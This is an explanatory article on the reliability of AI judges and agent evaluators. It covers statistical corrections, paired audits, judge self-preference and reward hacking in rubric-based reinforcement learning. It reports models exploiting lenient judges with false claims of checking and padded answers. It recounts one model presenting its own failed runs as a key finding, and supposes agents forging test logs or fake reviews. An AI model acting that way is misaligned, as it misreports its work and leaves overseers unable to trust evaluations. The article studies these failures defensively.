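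Li also found one confident reversal, in a separate test on customer-service conversations. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the final state of the shop's database, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The shop's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about 7 times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. The database check doesn't cover this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

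The judge was arguably right to enforce the policy. It applied a stricter standard than the database check, and the two agents differed in how well they met that standard. A developer has to decide whether the rule counts before comparing the agents, because no statistical correction can settle that.

### Why old error rates don't correct a new score

If a judge's error rates are known, it seems natural to correct for them. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of good work that the judge accepts and $b$ its false pass rate. The share of all work that the judge accepts is

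$$q = ap + b(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

The correction works if $a$ and $b$ describe the work being judged. Suppose the old version of an agent truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 55%. The judge accepts 90% of good work from both, but it accepts 20% of the old version's bad work and 30% of the new version's. The judged rates are then

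$$q_{\text{old}} = 0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.55$$

$$q_{\text{new}} = 0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.63$$

The developer has tested the judge only on the old version's work, so they correct both scores with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$. For the new version, the corrected score is $(0.63 - 0.2)/0.7 = 0.614$.

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
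| Judged | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 50% | 61.4% | 11.4 points |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The correction makes the comparison worse because the judged gain contains two errors that partly cancel. The judge sometimes confuses good and bad work, which shrinks the real gain from 5 points to $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$. It is also more lenient towards the new version, wrongly accepting another 10% of the 45% of tasks that version fails, which adds 4.5 points. Dividing by 0.7 restores the 3.5 points to 5 but also inflates the 4.5 points to 6.4.

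The correction inflates this kind of error more as $a - b$ gets smaller. For Li's three judges, $a - b$ was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied the error by about 3 to 5. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the division also inflates. But the average error grew only 1.7 times for simulated judges with constant error rates, compared with 5.2 times for the real ones.

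Rerunning the evaluator on a saved set of labelled outputs can show that the evaluator has changed, for example because the provider updated its underlying model. But the saved outputs come from older versions of the system being evaluated, so they can't show how the evaluator will treat the new version's mistakes.

### Labelling both versions on the same tasks

The remedy is a paired audit, in which the developer runs both versions on randomly drawn tasks and obtains reference labels for both results from program tests or experts. The difference between the two labelled success rates is a sound estimate of the real gain, whatever errors the evaluator makes, because it doesn't use the evaluator's verdicts.

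The verdicts can still make the estimate a little more precise. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the labels with the verdicts on all the tasks:

$$\hat{D} = D_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(Z_{\text{all}} - Z_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $D_{\text{labelled}}$ is the gain according to the labels. $Z_{\text{all}}$ and $Z_{\text{labelled}}$ are the gains according to the evaluator on all tasks and on the labelled tasks only. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the verdicts count. Suppose the labels show a gain of 6 points, while the evaluator finds 9 points on those tasks and 8 on the whole set. The new version seems to do slightly better on the labelled tasks than on the whole set, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls to $6 + (8 - 9) = 5$ points. If the evaluator is lenient towards the new version, both $Z$ terms rise, so the effect cancels out on average.

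Li simulated audits of 80 tasks for the coding agents and compared the widths of the resulting 95% intervals.

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 points |
| Labels and verdicts, full weight ($\lambda = 1$) | 19.8 points |
| Labels and verdicts, weight tuned to the data | 14.2 points |

At full weight, the verdicts added more noise than information. With a tuned weight, they narrowed the interval by only about 5%. On a set of web-browsing tasks with different judges, the reduction was 13%.

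Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and the judges were less accurate than usual on those tasks. The correlation between the judged and the true difference on a task was typically about 0.2.

Even the best of these intervals is too wide to establish a 5-point gain. In a planning example, Li considers two versions whose results differ on a quarter of 300 tasks, with a true gap of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a developer must label 217 of the tasks without a judge or 202 with one. The judge is more useful for deciding which comparisons to audit.

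### What should hold for agent evaluators

The algebra applies to any evaluator with two error rates, including a person, so an agent evaluator also needs fresh labels when the judged system changes. For the same reason, the limits of a saved test set also apply to agent evaluators. Disagreements about what counts as success, like the one about the shop's policy, can also arise with an agent evaluator because they come from the criteria rather than from missing evidence.

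Agent evaluators may also accept more bad work from stronger systems, but this needs testing. Li notes that judges able to run code may make different errors. An agent that runs a patch can reject one that looks right but crashes, so running code should remove many of the false passes in the study. But a stronger coding agent may have already run the obvious tests itself, leaving mistakes only in rare cases that the evaluator doesn't try either.

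Some evidence already suggests that an agent evaluator's errors depend on the system it evaluates. When the evaluator in the DevAI study had only the finished files, it overrated GPT-Pilot but not OpenHands. Its errors were small, however. On OpenHands, $a - b$ was about 0.8, so a correction would multiply a difference in leniency by only 1.25. Verdicts this accurate might also save far more than 5% of the labelling.

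A developer can test this by comparing the evaluator's false pass rates on the two versions' failures. Reliably distinguishing a false pass rate of 20% from one of 30% requires roughly 290 independent, labeled failures from each version.

### When a model judges its own work

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, is another error that depends on the source of the work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's tasks, such as designing charts and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

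Such preferences can hide serious faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round of the same project, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A judge that also misread the failures would probably count the finding as a strength.

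Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias toward its own output when judging, and sometimes increased it.

A preference for AI work can also be correct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard study of feedback on unpublished research papers. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI-written reviews to those by well-paid experts in a large majority of cases, and without the editors' verdicts, the AI judge's preference would have looked like bias.

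To separate bias from quality, a researcher has to compare items that are equally good or bad. Li did this with failed web-browsing tasks. All 15 evaluators in the test accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. The difference for the judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 5.7 points, close to that average, so its leniency is not clear evidence of self-preference. A judge based on Llama was stricter with Llama's failures than with those of other agents.

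A judge model can have a real preference for its own output without recognising it as its own, because the same preference for a certain style may affect both how it writes and what it scores highly. Using a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of this bias, though models from different companies share many errors. An agent evaluator that checks narrow criteria against outside sources should be less influenced by style, but a developer can confirm this only by testing it on labelled work from several models.

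### Why training finds an evaluator's mistakes

You et al. list providing rewards for reinforcement learning as one of the main uses of model verdicts. Training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more common, but the training software cannot distinguish deserved high scores from mistaken ones.

Evaluator mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous in training than random ones, which do limited harm. If an evaluator accepts 90% of good reports and a random 5% of bad ones, good reports still receive a much higher average reward, so training favours them.

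Suppose an evaluator accepts every report containing the sentence "All figures were checked against primary sources", even if the sentence is false, and rejects all other bad reports. If 5% of bad reports contain the sentence before training, the false pass rate is 5%. But a bad report with the sentence receives a reward of 1, while an ordinary good report receives 0.9 on average, so training will make the sentence more common. Once every report contains it, the false pass rate is 100%, although the evaluator hasn't changed.

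Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stays flat or falls. The model doesn't have to intend it. Human judges are vulnerable too, and Li cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

### Experiments with imperfect rewards

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies rechecked the answers but did not affect the training.

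At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
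| New credits rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel 83% of the time before training, which might have seemed acceptable in a test. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate collection of medical questions, the model trained with the weak judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

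The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the required one. A better judge therefore made fewer errors, but training could still exploit all three kinds.

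The researchers trained each configuration only once, and the panel's verdicts could be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the second problem by using tasks that a program can score exactly. Its researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the outcomes of policy rules written as code. They deliberately damaged the scoring program in seven ways and used the exact version to track the true reward. Training with one overly lenient version led to a lower true reward than training with the exact version in every repeated run, though not always by a statistically clear margin. The models exploited a second lenient version even more.

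### A high score on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

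The second set of judgements also included ratings from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on verified correctness or things to avoid. The model could therefore gain more by adding material than it lost when some of it was wrong, and its answers grew longer and included more false claims. The researchers present this only as a likely explanation, because they did not train with a different balance of criteria.

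The result also makes the encouraging findings from HealthBench harder to interpret. HealthBench scores answers with its own rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is on what an answer should contain, so a rising score may partly reflect the same reward for adding material.

The rewards in these experiments came from programs and fixed-context judges, so the experiments don't show how well an agent evaluator would work in training. An agent could look up the added medical claims and reject the false ones, but only if the rubric required it to check them. Using an agent evaluator would also give the trained model new ways to earn an undeserved pass. A coding agent could learn to write a false test log or change the files that the evaluator inspects. It might even learn to insert a false expert review into its own work, like the notes that misled the judges Brown and colleagues tested.

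### Which defences have evidence behind them

The evidence most clearly supports using a more accurate judge. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments, the panel, judging without the rubric, rated the trained model's overall quality below the original's, but using the strong judge cut the loss by more than half. On science questions, the average loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31 points. A developer who uses a cheaper judge to save money may therefore end up with a worse trained model.

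Stopping early also helps, but the reward can't show when to stop, because with the weak judge it kept rising until the end. The researchers propose a signal that needs no second judge. They let the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

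The logarithms are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. When $\Delta$ stops rising, further training is probably no longer improving the answers. In all four experiments, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, $\Delta$ can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble its answers with that rubric.

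A developer can also change the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which changing the rubric during training, or penalising specific faults, helped reduce the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues cite another 2025 study that added criteria against tricks such as long passages of self-praise. These penalties cover only faults that somebody has already noticed, so people still have to read the outputs during training to find new ones.

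Limiting what the judge sees gives the model being trained less to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check every criterion that code can settle and shows the judge only the material needed for the rest. In the invented example, a judge that received a single figure and its source would not see the claim that everything had been checked.

The paired audit also works during training. At intervals, the developer can collect answers to the same questions from the model before training and from the current model, and have people label both sets without seeing the verdicts. If the pass rate has risen by 20 points according to the evaluator but by 5 according to the labels, the evaluator's errors account for the other 15. The developer can then go back to an earlier copy of the model and add the wrongly accepted answers to the evaluator's test set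 before training continues.
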